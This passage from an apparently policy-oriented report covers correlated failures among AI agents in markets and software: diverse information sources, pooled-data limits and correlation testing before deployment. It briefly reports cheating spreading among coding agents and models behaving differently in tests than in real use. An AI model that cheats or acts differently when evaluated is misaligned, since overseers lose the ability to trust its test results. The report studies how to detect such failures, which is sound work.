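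Giving agents different information sources can help in cases where giving them different models cannot. In the earlier package-server example, if half of the agents relied on a source that did not carry the false warning, 3,000 requests would arrive each minute and none would fail. Owners could also require two sources to agree before an agent acts. If each source wrongly reports an attack on 1 percent of days, and their errors are independent, both are wrong on one day in 10,000. If one source republishes the other, both are wrong on one day in 100. Requiring agreement would also slow the response to real attacks, because agents would have to wait for the second report.

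A firm that adds a second model for variety must pay to test and maintain it, and that model may be worse at the job. Much of the benefit goes to other firms. Nagaraj and Lee find that owners who each look after their own interests invest too little in preventing cyberattacks, and that the shortfall grows with how far harm can spread. This is a good argument for regulation, but a rule that only counted suppliers would be inadequate because some models from different companies make nearly the same mistakes.

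#### Limits on pooled data

The limits in the rent judgments could also work for purchasing agents. If one vendor ran agents for competing manufacturers, a similar rule could stop it from using one customer's private purchase plans to advise another. That would make coordination harder, but it would not prevent a rush after a false shortage report, because every agent could still read it.

A strict ban could get in the way of a cap, because someone has to combine the firms' orders to know that agents at many firms are about to sell $20 billion of shares. The firms could send that data to an exchange or regulator, but never to the vendor that advises them, and the exchange or regulator would report only whether the total is too high. The firms would have to trust whoever held the data, and a regulator's warning that the total was high could itself start a rush to sell.

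#### Correlation tests before deployment

A test could run a new model on the same cases as the models already in use and count how often they fail together. Suppose two models each fail on 10 of 1,000 cases. They should share 0.1 failures on average if their failures are unrelated, and about five if the correlation is 0.5. A test of 1,000 cases can therefore detect a strong correlation even when failures are rare, provided it includes the kinds of situations where the models fail.

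Tests should use the instructions and risk rules the agents will have in real use, since two different models with the same loss limit may sell on the same day. Some trials should also let agents see one another's actions or change a shared price. Comparing agents in isolation would have missed how cheating spread among Vaid's coding agents. However, Breeden mentions evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real use.

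No firm can run the whole test alone, because it does not know which models and instructions its competitors use. A regulator could require that information from the firms it supervises. The ESRB favours pooling such work across EU authorities, particularly if they have to test models before firms may use them, because testing is expensive and the same few providers serve every country. Software maintenance has no equivalent regulator, so a large customer or an insurer could ask for test results before signing a contract, but it would see only the agents covered by that contract.
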